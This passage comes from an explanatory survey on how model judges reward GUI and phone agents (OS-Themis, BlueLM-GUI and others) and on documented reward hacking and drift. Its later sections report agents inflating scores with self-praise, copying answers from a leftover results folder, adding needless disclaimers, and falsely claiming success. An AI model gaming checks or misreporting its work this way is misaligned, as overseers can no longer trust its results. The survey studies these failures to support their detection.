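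SEAgent's result is the most informative about precision and recall. On the benchmark's Android attempts, its judge passed 18% of successes and about 3% of failures, while ZeroGUI's passed 90% of successes and 26% of failures. By the formula in the appendix, SEAgent's judge should push the agent towards success less than a quarter as strongly as ZeroGUI's. In practice, the two did about equally well, each leading by two tasks with one of the agents. GRPO may explain part of this, because it divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare rewards more weight. The result fits Li and colleagues' view that precision can make up for much lost recall.

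The smaller agent also trained on 1,024 tasks, with the larger version of OS-Themis as the judge. It reached 55.6% on AndroidWorld, 10.3 points more than the untrained agent, and solved about five more tasks than it did after the shorter training. No agent trained on as many tasks with any other judge, so it is unknown whether the choice of judge matters more or less as training continues.

### Filtering 15,110 attempts

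Li and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that agents can evolve by themselves. They collected 15,110 attempts at generated tasks in Android apps and used DigiRL, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis separately to select the successful ones. They then fine-tuned the two agents on each selection. With OS-Themis's selection, the smaller agent gained 6.9 points on AndroidWorld and the larger one 5.0, clearly more than with the other judges' selections. Fine-tuning on all the attempts lowered the scores.

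The harm from unfiltered data shows that the judge's filtering is necessary. The judges are harder to compare here than in the GRPO experiment because each passes a different share of the attempts, so the training sets differ in size as well as quality.

The experiment was also only one round of exploring, filtering and training. The improved agents did not collect new attempts, so the result does not show whether the gains would continue over more rounds or whether the judge's mistakes would build up.

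### AdaptRubric: a second comparison

Xiong and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Xiaomi developed AdaptRubric, a judge that works from a written list of criteria. A model first assigns the task to one of eight types, such as deleting something or sending a message, and looks up the criteria for that type. It then adds at most two checks specific to the instruction. A model then judges up to ten screenshots against the combined list. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, AdaptRubric uses about 19,000 tokens per attempt, while OS-Themis uses 173,000.

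One of their examples appears to be the same "Hello, World!" note, where the text ended up below the existing sentence instead of at the top. AdaptRubric marked the attempt as failed because its list included the position of the text. OS-Themis marked it as failed in its own paper but passed it here, so its verdict seems to vary with the underlying model or between runs.

To compare the judges in training, Xiong and colleagues used GRPO on MobileWorld, a benchmark of 117 phone tasks, with the agent MAI-UI-8B:

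| Judge in training | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 19.70 | 23 |
| ZeroGUI | 22.22 | 26 |
| OS-Themis | 22.22 | 26 |
| DigiRL | 23.08 | 27 |
| AdaptRubric | 23.93 | 28 |

The agents trained with the four judges scored within two tasks of each other, and the margin of error on AdaptRubric's result is one task. The agent trained with DigiRL, the least accurate judge in Li and colleagues' test, came second. The untrained agent's score comes from another group's paper, so even the gain of three to five tasks over it is uncertain. AdaptRubric may also have had a small advantage, because Xiong and colleagues wrote its criteria partly from labelled attempts at MobileWorld tasks.

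These results show that a more accurate judge does not reliably produce a measurably better agent on a benchmark of this size. They do not contradict the AndroidWorld experiment, since the training was short and the agent rarely succeeded.

A test without training separated the judges more clearly. Xiong and colleagues collected ten attempts at each of 113 AndroidWorld tasks. Each judge went through up to seven attempts per task and chose the first one it considered successful. The table compares the success rate of the chosen attempts with that of a random choice. The recall figures follow from the accuracy and false-positive rates in the paper.

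| Judge | Successes passed (r) | Failures passed (f) | r − f | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Themis | 63 | 11 | 52 | 2.2 |
| DigiRL | 84 | 23 | 61 | 7.5 |
| ZeroGUI | 88 | 15 | 73 | 10.1 |
| AdaptRubric | 88 | 11 | 76 | 11.9 |

The gains rank in the same order as r − f, the quantity from OS-Themis's appendix. OS-Themis passed the fewest failures but helped least, because it rejected more than a third of the successes. DigiRL passed twice as many failures and still produced three times the gain. Choosing among finished attempts is different from training on them, but in both cases a judge can lose more by rejecting successes than it gains by passing fewer failures.

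## BlueLM-GUI: the loop on hundreds of real phones

In September 2026, the phone maker vivo, whose AI lab also co-authored UI-Genie, published *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. It describes a phone agent that practises on hundreds of physical phones with live apps and signed-in accounts. OS-Themis and AdaptRubric judge attempts from screenshots, but vivo can also read the phones' files and logs, and it asks people to settle cases its judges disagree on.

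The agent starts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. It first trains on several million examples, mostly steps from phone attempts cleaned only by simple rules. It then imitates a smaller set of verified attempts, and finally trains with reinforcement learning.

### Writing tasks for real phones

Attempts on real phones are slow, so impossible tasks waste a lot of time. To write feasible tasks, vivo first maps what each app can do. An agent explores the app, a model arranges the functions the agent finds into a tree, and people prune the tree. A language model then turns the functions into requests, imitating eight kinds of user, such as a hurried delivery rider. The requests range from step-by-step instructions to vague hints.

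For tasks that span several apps, the system also keeps a map of how pages connect. A product page in the shopping app Taobao supplies a product name, and the search page of its rival JD.com accepts one, so the model can write a task comparing prices between the two. If a route fails on a phone, the system marks it as temporarily unreachable and stops writing tasks that need it, whereas WebRL had no such feedback from its sites.

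Before each automatic attempt, the system closes background apps and erases the target app's data from the phone, but not data on the app company's servers. Each phone has its own SIM card and imitates human finger movements so that apps' security systems don't block it. A safety filter stops actions that involve money, private data or prohibited content.

### Three judges and a human ruling

Three judges evaluate each finished attempt, and each looks at different evidence:

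- The state judge reads system data, such as files, database logs and network traffic, to check the end result.
- The milestone judge divides the task into sub-goals and checks whether the agent reached them.
- The path judge follows the whole sequence of screens and actions, looking for pointless detours and for apparent progress that never reaches the goal.

All three also apply the same safety checklist, which covers direct payments, sensitive permissions, private data and irreversible actions. If any judge finds a violation, the attempt counts as a failure, and the other two cannot outvote it. Otherwise, the verdict follows these rules:

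| State judge | Milestone and path judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one does not object | Success |
| Success | Both object | A person decides |
| Failure | Any combination | Failure |
| Cannot tell | Both pass the attempt | Success |
| Cannot tell | Both fail the attempt | Failure |
| Cannot tell | They disagree | A person decides |

The judges can also attribute a failure to the environment, for example when an app crashes or the network fails. The system then tries to fix the phone and repeats the attempt.

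The state judge is most useful for tasks such as changing a phone setting or downloading a file. It often cannot read the result of a task in another company's app, so many verdicts probably depend on the other two judges. vivo does not report how often this happens.

Human rulings settle individual cases and also help vivo adjust the judges' thresholds and prompts. The researchers write that the judges therefore agree more and more often. But judges can agree more often without judging better. Suppose the state judge cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded, and the milestone and path judges each wrongly pass 20% of failed attempts. If their errors are independent, they both pass 4% of failures and disagree on 32%, which go to a person. If they make exactly the same errors, they both pass 20% of failures and never disagree, so no cases go to a person and five times as many failures enter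 the training data.

The adjustments could make the judges more accurate, more alike or both. To find out, people would have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. vivo reports neither such a check nor any accuracy figures for its judges.

### Retiring, keeping and repairing tasks

After each round of reinforcement learning, the new agent attempts each practice task several times. If it always succeeds, the system retires the task. If it sometimes succeeds, the task stays, because GRPO needs mixed results. If it always fails, the task leaves the pool and the failed attempts go to a repair module.

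The number of attempts affects whether a task is retired or appears unsolvable. With eight attempts, the number vivo uses for each task in training, a task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of being retired, and one that it solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of appearing unsolvable. As with WebRL's filter, false positives can also keep an impossible task in the pool.

Retiring mastered tasks also makes forgetting harder to notice. WebRL's agent got worse on the map site as it improved elsewhere, and a loop that never returns to mastered tasks could miss such a decline.

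Successful attempts enter a permanent collection for fine-tuning. vivo's researchers argue that a correct attempt stays correct. However, attempts wrongly judged successful also remain in the collection, and correct ones can become outdated when an app changes.

### Three ways to repair a failure

Before repairing a failed attempt, the system looks for the cause in a fixed order. It first checks for problems with the phone, app or network, then for a badly written task or a faulty judging rule, and attributes the failure to the agent only if it finds none of these. This order matters because an attempt that stops after a network failure can look much like one in which the agent lost track of the task.

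vivo illustrates one of the repairs with a shopping task. The user asks the agent to find Sony XM5 headphones on Taobao and JD.com, compare the prices and order from the cheaper shop. The agent finds and compares both prices but cannot check out because the account has no payment method.

The system could repair this attempt by deleting the checkout steps and having a stronger model, called the teacher, rewrite the instruction so that the agent only has to compare the prices and note which shop is cheaper. The attempt then becomes a correct example of an easier task, much like the examples NNetNav produces.

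The shortened example teaches the agent to compare prices, but not what to do when it cannot pay. The agent has an action for handing control to the user, which vivo wants it to use before any payment, but deleting the checkout removes the screen where it could have practised this.

Suppose instead that the agent had opened the page for a different headphone model on JD.com. The system could then keep the correct steps before the mistake and have the teacher supply the right tap. People handle cases where the teacher has low confidence. The phone cannot return to its earlier state, so the system never executes the corrected tap. The example therefore contains a model's or a person's opinion of the right action, but not its result.

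If the agent often forgot the first price while looking up the second, the system would group these failures and have the teacher write new tasks that require the same skill, such as remembering and comparing prices from three shops, then ordering from the cheapest. Correcting attempts one by one would not fix the weakness. The new tasks go into the reinforcement learning pool and also guide later task writing. WebRL and SEAgent also write tasks from failures, but vivo's system first looks for an error that recurs across tasks.

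### Rewarding progress and efficiency

The three judges sort attempts into the collections, but they do not set the reward for reinforcement learning. That reward comes from a separate language model, which evaluates each attempt several times and takes a majority vote. The formula is

R = 0.5 · (N_done / N_nec) + 0.5 · (N_nec / T)

Here N_nec is the number of sub-goals the task requires, N_done is the number the agent reached and T is the number of steps it took. Suppose the shortened headphone task has three sub-goals: finding the price on Taobao, finding it on JD.com and noting the cheaper shop. An agent that completes all three in 12 steps receives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3/12, or 0.625. With 20 steps, the limit in training, it receives 0.575. If it completes only two sub-goals in 12 steps, it receives 0.458.

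The formula as printed is seriously flawed because an agent that gives up after one step, without reaching any sub-goals, receives 0.5 · 3/1 = 1.5, more than twice the reward for completing the task in 12 steps. vivo's researchers say the second term measures how many of the agent's steps were needed, so their software probably counts only the needed steps that the agent took, or caps the term.

The judge also rates each step as +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless and −1 if it led the task off course. The system standardises these ratings within the attempt and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage. In an attempt with nine necessary steps and one harmful one, the average rating is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6. Each good step therefore gains 0.33, and the bad step loses 3. If the attempt did well and has an advantage of +1, the bad step ends up at −2, so training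 discourages it, whereas plain GRPO would have reinforced it along with the other steps.

### Live phones and recorded attempts

vivo tested how much live practice matters by training the same fine-tuned agent in two ways. One version learned from attempts collected in advance, so the phone never responded to its new choices. The other acted in live software. The table shows success rates on MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, vivo's easier benchmark:

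| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts | 73.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on live devices | 82.0 |

vivo does not give the number of tasks in this benchmark, so the fall of one point may well be noise. The gain of 7.1 points from live practice is more convincing. The researchers attribute it to the agent seeing the results of its own new choices, which recordings cannot show.

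The experiment compares live practice with recordings. It doesn't compare phones with emulators, which would also respond to the agent's actions, so it doesn't support vivo's conclusion that reinforcement learning needs real phones. Although vivo describes the training as running entirely on physical phones, its own account of the training settings lists "hundreds of real devices and Android emulators".

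### A rebuilt judge

In another experiment, vivo changed the judge that supplies the reward. The old judge evaluated each attempt once, as a whole, and passed it if it met any one of several conditions. The new judge required an attempt to meet every condition on a list, each tied to a particular screenshot. It also judged each attempt five times. The agent trained with the new judge scored 77.42% on the harder MobileGUI-VBench, compared with 72.52% for the agent trained with the old one.

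vivo's researchers credit more accurate measurement of the same goal. But they changed the criteria and the number of judging passes together, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. Repeated judging mainly removes random errors, whereas only better criteria can fix a loose rule that always lets a certain kind of failure through.

The gain is also uncertain, since it amounts to about seven tasks out of 150. It is more consistent with the OS-Themis experiments than with the AdaptRubric ones on how much the judge matters, but MobileGUI-VBench also uses models as judges. If the new judge's conditions resemble those of the benchmark's judges, the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that style of judging.

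### What the finished agent achieved

The finished agent scored 87.4% on MobileGUI-VBench and 84.9% on AndroidWorld. The table compares it with its base model and with Seed2.1-Pro, the strongest other model on vivo's benchmark:

| Model | MobileGUI-VBench | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base model) | 42.2 | 71.1 |
| Seed2.1-Pro | 82.3 | 72.4 |
| BlueLM-GUI | 87.4 | 84.9 |

AndroidWorld provides the more independent evidence because its own programs check the results. The agent scored 13.8 points higher than the base model, or about 16 of 116 tasks, so it clearly improved at operating phones, not just at satisfying vivo's judges. The researchers call its score the best among open-source models, but their table lists Qwen3.8-Max, which they classify as open source, at 85.3%, a difference of less than one task.

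The agent gained 45.2 points on MobileGUI-VBench, more than three times as much. There, several fine-tuned models judge each attempt with different sets of rules. An attempt counts as successful if all the models pass it, and experts decide when the models disagree. As with the training judges, an error that all the models make doesn't trigger human review.

The larger gain also has an innocent explanation, which is that vivo trained its agent for situations the benchmark often tests, while general-purpose models had no comparable preparation. Nearly 40% of the tasks test whether the agent involves the user at the right moment, and some others require it to refuse. An agent that makes a decision about money or private data without handing control to the user fails, even if it appears to complete the task. vivo also chose many of the test scenarios from its own models' earlier failures.

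Much of the agent's improvement came before reinforcement learning. On the easier benchmark, the base model scored 36.6%, and the fine-tuned agent scored 74.9% before live practice began. The unchecked steps from phone attempts helped. In an earlier comparison using the same fine-tuning data, adding pre-training on these steps and some general data raised the score from 64.1% to 70.8%. Unfiltered attempts harmed the agents in the OS-Themis experiments, but such data may be useful early in training if verified attempts follow.

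People still do much of the work. In one method of collecting examples, a person checks and corrects every step before the phone executes it. People also resolve disagreements between the judges, repair difficult steps and revise every benchmark task. vivo lists reducing this human involvement as future work.

vivo publishes no results for successive rounds of the loop, so its figures cannot show whether the agent keeps improving as it repeats the cycle, or whether the judges' errors build up. None of its experiments removes the human rulings, the retirement of mastered tasks or any of the three repairs, so their individual value is unknown. vivo also plans to make its benchmark harder as the agent improves. A comparison across rounds would need at least one test that stays the same.

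### Xiaomi-GUI-0 and Qwen-UI-Agent

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes a system that repairs failures while the phone is still running. A teacher model scores each step of an attempt. If the agent's scores stay low for several steps, the teacher takes over for a limited time, returns to a workable route and hands back control. The training data therefore includes the mistake, the recovery and the phone's real responses, which vivo's corrections of stored attempts cannot provide. People also replay other failed attempts, find the first important error and write down the correct action with a reason.

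Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of tasks on RealMobile, the company's own benchmark of 100 tasks on physical phones, and 78.9% on AndroidWorld. Rules written by experts check the RealMobile results. Both scores are averages of four runs. The team reports no results for successive rounds and no experiment without the failure recycling.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes a more automated loop. AI agents analyse failures, choose weaknesses to work on and create new tasks with suitable starting files and accounts. They also write checking programs where possible. About 10,000 tasks with such programs supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, while a model that judges single steps selects examples for fine-tuning. The team found that this selection worked at least as well as keeping whole attempts that passed a checking program.

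Alibaba's rule for moving tasks also avoids two weaknesses of vivo's. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves go into a monitoring pool, where it still attempts them occasionally. A mastered task returns to full training if the agent's performance on it declines, and a hard one returns when the agent starts to solve it.

Live practice with these rewards also made the agent less likely to claim success when it had failed. On OSWorld, the share of its claimed successes that failed the final check fell by 11.2%, and the agent inspected its work more often before finishing.

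Alibaba uses a majority vote of five models to judge its tests on physical phones and, unlike vivo, publishes a comparison with human judgments. The vote agreed with people on 92.8% of 666 attempts. Most of those attempts were successes, however, so the high overall agreement can hide missed failures. The models passed 17 of the 166 attempts (about 10%) that people said had failed because of an agent error.

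Alibaba's researchers also tried to automate the whole development process and found that current models could not manage it reliably. People still monitor the loop and correct its errors.

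## Reward hacking and drift: documented failures

Without round-by-round scores from vivo or Xiaomi, outsiders cannot tell whether the judges' pass rates rose faster than the agents' real success. Reward hacking can cause such a gap even if the judge never changes. On the headline task, the agent might learn that the closing message "Headline copied and checked" earns a pass whatever the note contains. Drift can cause the same gap without reward hacking, for example when a judge retrained on its own verdicts starts making the same mistakes as the agent.

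People can usually fix an exploit once they find it, but drift is harder to fix because there is no particular behaviour to forbid. Both look like progress in the judge's scores, so detecting either requires a separate measurement that isn't used in training.

### GUI agents with two scores

Few published training runs of GUI agents include such a measurement. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest one. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the operating system, with a different judge in each run. The judge that set the reward and OSWorld's checking program each gave a verdict on every training attempt. The table shows how the two pass rates changed over 75 updates, in percentage points. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the program's.

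| Judge setting the reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in checked success | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

With CUAJudge, five sixths of the apparent progress did not show up in the programs' checks. In ACuRL, human evaluators had confirmed about 94% of this judge's passes, but they saw only the screenshots, whereas a program can also detect an unsaved file. The number of tasks may matter too. ACuRL generated 256 new tasks per round, so each came up about five times. Wan and colleagues had only 12 to 24 training tasks per group, so each came up 25 to 50 times, which gave the agent many more chances to find the judge's errors on it.

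Wan and colleagues do not describe how the agent earned the extra passes, but another of their experiments suggests one possibility. They took 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and showed CUAJudge that screenshot along with others from the same attempt. As they added more screenshots, precision fell from 56% to 45% and recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect. CUAJudge may therefore be more likely to wrongly pass a long, busy attempt, and an agent could learn to produce one. SeekJudge reduces this risk by working from a written timeline and examining one chosen screenshot at a time.

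The checking programs also make mistakes. On about 1,000 attempts from the OS-Themis benchmark, a judge built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex disagreed with the program 71 times. A person who did not know which verdict was which agreed with the judge in 48 of those cases, or about 5% of all attempts. Errors at a similar rate could explain SeekJudge's 4.2 points, but not a gap that widened by 25 points.

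On held-out tasks, agents trained with CUAJudge completed 25.1% on average, compared with 25.6% for OS-Themis, 30.2% for the checking programs and 31.6% for SeekJudge. The CUAJudge run, which had the widest gap, therefore did about as well as the OS-Themis run, whose judge was too strict, and the main harm from the hacking was wasted training. A different agent, UI-TARS-1.5, scored slightly higher when trained with CUAJudge than with the checking programs, though the difference was within the noise.

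SeekJudge's result needs a qualification because Wan and colleagues fitted its final scoring step to about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's programs. On one group of tasks, its lead over the checking programs shrank from 8.4 points to 6.1 when they used a version fitted to other data.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports reward hacking in an artificial interface made of generated screens and icons. The agent hacked the reward when it trained by exploring the interface over many steps, and the researchers countered this by changing the actions available to it. Changing the actions is easier in a navigation exercise than on a phone, where the agent has to type, scroll and decide when to stop.

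*OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of GUI judges against human labels and found that their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks. This happened because the judges relied more on the agent's written history than on the screen, a weakness an agent could exploit because it completely controls that text. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train new judges to avoid false successes, and report that these matched commercial judges at a small fraction of the cost.

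### Rewarding an unfinished task

The other documented cases come from outside GUI training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a nut on a peg, using a vision-language model to judge from video whether each attempt had succeeded. Over five runs, the rewards from the model rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful while the arm was still picking up the nut, so the arm could earn the reward without placing the nut on the peg.

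Their remedy adjusts the judge's instructions before training starts, using three to ten demonstrations. A demonstration with T steps becomes T clips, each ending one step later than the last, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instructions to maximise

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips passed)

The small weight is meant to suppress false positives, but it also gives a judge that rejects everything a score of 1.00, higher than the 0.99 for a judge that passes every success and only 2% of the failures. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

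They report that training improved on several simulated tasks and that a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot. However, the clips all come from competent demonstrations, so the judge learns to recognise an early stage of correct work but not the mistakes a later agent may make. UI-Genie's shortened recordings had the same limitation.

### Wording that pleases the judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's action. Its predictions include text descriptions of phone and desktop screens. During reinforcement learning, a language model judge scored each prediction on five criteria. The predictor learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt, which raised its scores without making its predictions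 more accurate.

The team removed the predictor's reasoning before the judge read the answer, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is fixed, so praise in those cases earns no points. It also wrote programs that check some of the predictions. The judge's total ranges from 5 to 25, a program gives either 0 or 25, and the team combines the two scores at a ratio of nine to one.

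If that ratio is a weighting, an agent loses 2.5 points for failing the program's check but gains 4.5 if its self-praise raises the average criterion score from 3 to 4 out of 5. The program checks alone would then be too weak to stop self-praise. The team found the combined reward stable in training but does not report how much each change contributed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) found the same behaviour in loops that rewrite an agent's instructions without retraining the model. The agents reviewed contracts, and a language model judged whether their explanations matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser added a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents became no better at finding faulty clauses.

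Agents can also hack a reward for honesty. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to earn such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers who were not mentioned in their instructions.

### Reading the answer key

Some of Wahi's agents had access to a folder that still held results from earlier evaluations, and they copied the expected answers from it. On a set of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. Across six sets of tasks, the cheating runs always scored 100%, while clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The clean environment also removed the agents' tools, which may explain part of the difference. A desktop agent has similar access to files, so a training machine should not hold the correct final documents that generators such as EvoCUA's produce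 with each task.

An accidental mistake in one of the 47 cases exposed the cheating. The case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each set of tasks, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can reveal cheating without anyone having to guess the method, but it could miss an agent that copied only some of the answers.

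### Stricter checks

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether a weak check causes hacking. In their logic puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The weak checker tested only whether the rule gave the right result for the listed trains, so a model could pass by writing "train 0 goes east" and so on, without giving a general rule.

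The researchers trained two identical models, changing only the checker. The stricter checker renamed all the trains before applying the rule, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still work. With the weaker checker, a gap between the two checkers' pass rates opened midway through training and kept widening, while with the stricter one it stayed near zero. A GUI equivalent would have the agent repeat the headline task with a different headline. This requires a whole new attempt, because a program can't reapply a series of taps the way it can reapply a rule.

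Asking a judge to check more can backfire if its checks are unreliable. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, and used a much larger model as the outside evaluator. When the reward covered little more than the form of the response, the evaluator classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking. A reward that compared responses with reference answers reduced this to 25.5%.

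Adding a reward for citing visual evidence, checked by keywords, raised the share to 27.7%. On ambiguous cases, it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The model could earn this reward by naming objects without using the image. Larger models hacked less, but even a 32-billion-parameter model hacked in 18.3% of its responses under the crudest reward.

### When a false positive spreads across tasks

The number of mistakes a judge makes does not determine which ones training will amplify. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with 64 multiplication problems and a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the judge accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of false positives fixed.

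| Problems accepting the same wrong answer | Wrong share of rewarded answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before training, the wrong share was 12.8%. Training therefore suppressed a wrong answer that only one problem accepted, but not one that every problem accepted. The cause is that all the problems use the same model parameters. A problem that accepts the wrong answer pushes up its probability on other problems too, and a problem that rejects it pushes it down. Under simplifying assumptions, the effect of the other problems has the same sign as

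u − V

where u is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the model's current pass rate. If u is 0.5, the wrong answer gains ground while the model passes 30% of the time and loses ground once it passes 80%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

The average of 16.0% was pulled up by one of the ten runs, which reached 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting share. But with training steps three times as large, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average.

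In a GUI loop, a checker would make a narrow error if it misread one app's save icon, and a broad error if it accepted a confident closing message as proof of success on any task. The study suggests fixing the broad error first, even if it accounts for fewer false positives. In the study, two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Nobody has tested this on a GUI agent, whose tasks have much less in common than multiplication problems do.

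Beyond learning individual exploits, an agent might learn a general tendency to do whatever its grader rewards. A better grader would not cure this, because the agent would pursue whatever the new one rewards. A specific loophole explains each of the cases of the robot arm, the contract agents and the puzzle models, so they are not evidence of this tendency.

### A judge tuned on fifteen cases

A judge can drift from what people want even when no agent exploits it. Wahi also built a loop to improve a judge that rated software folders from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 folders, the judge matched human experts' scores exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

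The judge agreed with the labels on 12 of the 15 tuning folders (80%) but on only 28 of all 54 folders (52%), so it agreed on 16 of the other 39 (41%). People had scored the 15 tuning folders, while a model adjusted to match those people had scored the other 39. The fall may therefore reflect overfitting, the labelling model's mistakes, or both. Scoring a random sample of the 39 by hand would separate the two causes.

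The judge had clear faults. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. Four attempts to correct such leniency by rewriting the scoring criteria failed. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is agreement on only three more folders than the original judge, so even this gain is uncertain.

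In one case, the loop's optimiser replaced the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the change.

Wrong labels can also damage the agent. For one set of contracts, the software that imported human decisions had a fault and recorded some violations as acceptable, so when the agent correctly reported a missing tax clause, the judge marked this as an error. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

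Testing on enough cases kept out of the loop can reveal this kind of overfitting. In Wahi's largest set, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, so it is encouraging but weak evidence. Most of the other sets held out only four to eight cases.

Even a large held-out set needs correct labels. The import fault would have affected both training and held-out cases, and only rechecking the original contracts could have revealed it.

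### Models that trained on their own votes

The clearest records of improvement followed by collapse come from mathematics. In these studies, a model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this roughly doubled accuracy on held-out tests at its peak. On two of the training sets, it worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but performance could collapse with longer training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the model's own reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

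An example shows why accuracy rises at first. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 40 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. The vote rewards the more common answer to each problem until the model always gives it. Overall accuracy then rises from 48% to 60%, because the model always answers the first 60 problems correctly and the other 40 incorrectly. Agreement with the vote rises from 64% to 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states more generally that, under this reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

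In this example, accuracy stops rising but never falls. The collapse requires problems to affect one another, as they did in the multiplication study. Giving the same answer to every problem produces perfect agreement, and an answer that wins on some problems can spread to others through the shared parameters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* cites an experiment in which training was stable with up to 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

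The paper also tested this explanation. In a simplified model, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In the full network, removing it shifted the instability to another shared pattern, and accuracy still fell.

Majority votes can sometimes stand in for correct answers when training a model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes push the model in a common direction. Errors that push in unrelated directions should largely cancel out in the average update. In a GUI loop, if the voters routinely accept the agent's closing message as true, the resulting errors would push the model in the same direction on every task.

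*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results for other imperfect judges of mathematics and programming. The table sets some of them beside the majority-vote result.

| Source of reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy roughly doubled, then collapsed |
| Model trained to score steps, used to score whole answers | Accuracy on school mathematics went from 71.1% to 31.2% |
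| Yes-or-no judge | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, and 88% of false positives were empty answers |
| Program tests with gaps | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, held-out accuracy changed by 0.2 |

The last row shows that a false gain can be harmless. Exploits can be as crude as an empty answer, and a rule against empty answers would have blocked most of those false positives.

The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends using a small set of problems with known answers, which was enough to find when performance peaked and keep the best version of the model. A GUI group could use 100 tasks with reliable automatic checkers. At a success rate of 50%, each score would have a standard error of five percentage points, so the set would reveal a collapse but could miss a slow decline. Stopping early also cannot fix the 40 problems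 in the example where the wrong answer had won.

### Retraining the judge

*EvoRS* (2026) argues that a fixed reward system becomes unreliable as the model it trains changes. It therefore revises the reward system based on the current model's responses and how each one earned its reward. In their survey, Hu and colleagues also recommend training reward models on current attempts, but they consider keeping a judge reliable during long training an open problem.

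Suppose the phone agent has learned to write a confident closing message under a wrong headline. If people or a program label 200 current attempts, these notes become examples of failure. The retrained judge can learn to reject them, which would stop the exploit from earning reward.

When the judge labels its own training examples, as UI-Genie's did for completed attempts, the new examples show what the agent now does but not whether it is right. Retraining on them only makes the judge more confident in its mistakes.

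Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, compared two ways of retraining a learned critic in simulated driving. Their loop trained a planner on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The critic chose the best of several proposed routes as the training target, and it also judged whether each new planner was better than the last. After every round, the researchers retrained the critic either on true driving scores or on its own preferences between proposals. They measured real progress in Boston, which the loop never used.

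On a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's estimate of the first round's progress was 0.095 too high with its own labels and 0.045 too high with true ones. In every run, the self-labelled critic approved one new planner that was worse in Boston than the planner it replaced. True labels therefore removed about half of the error. The remainder has another source, which Huang and colleagues separate as follows:

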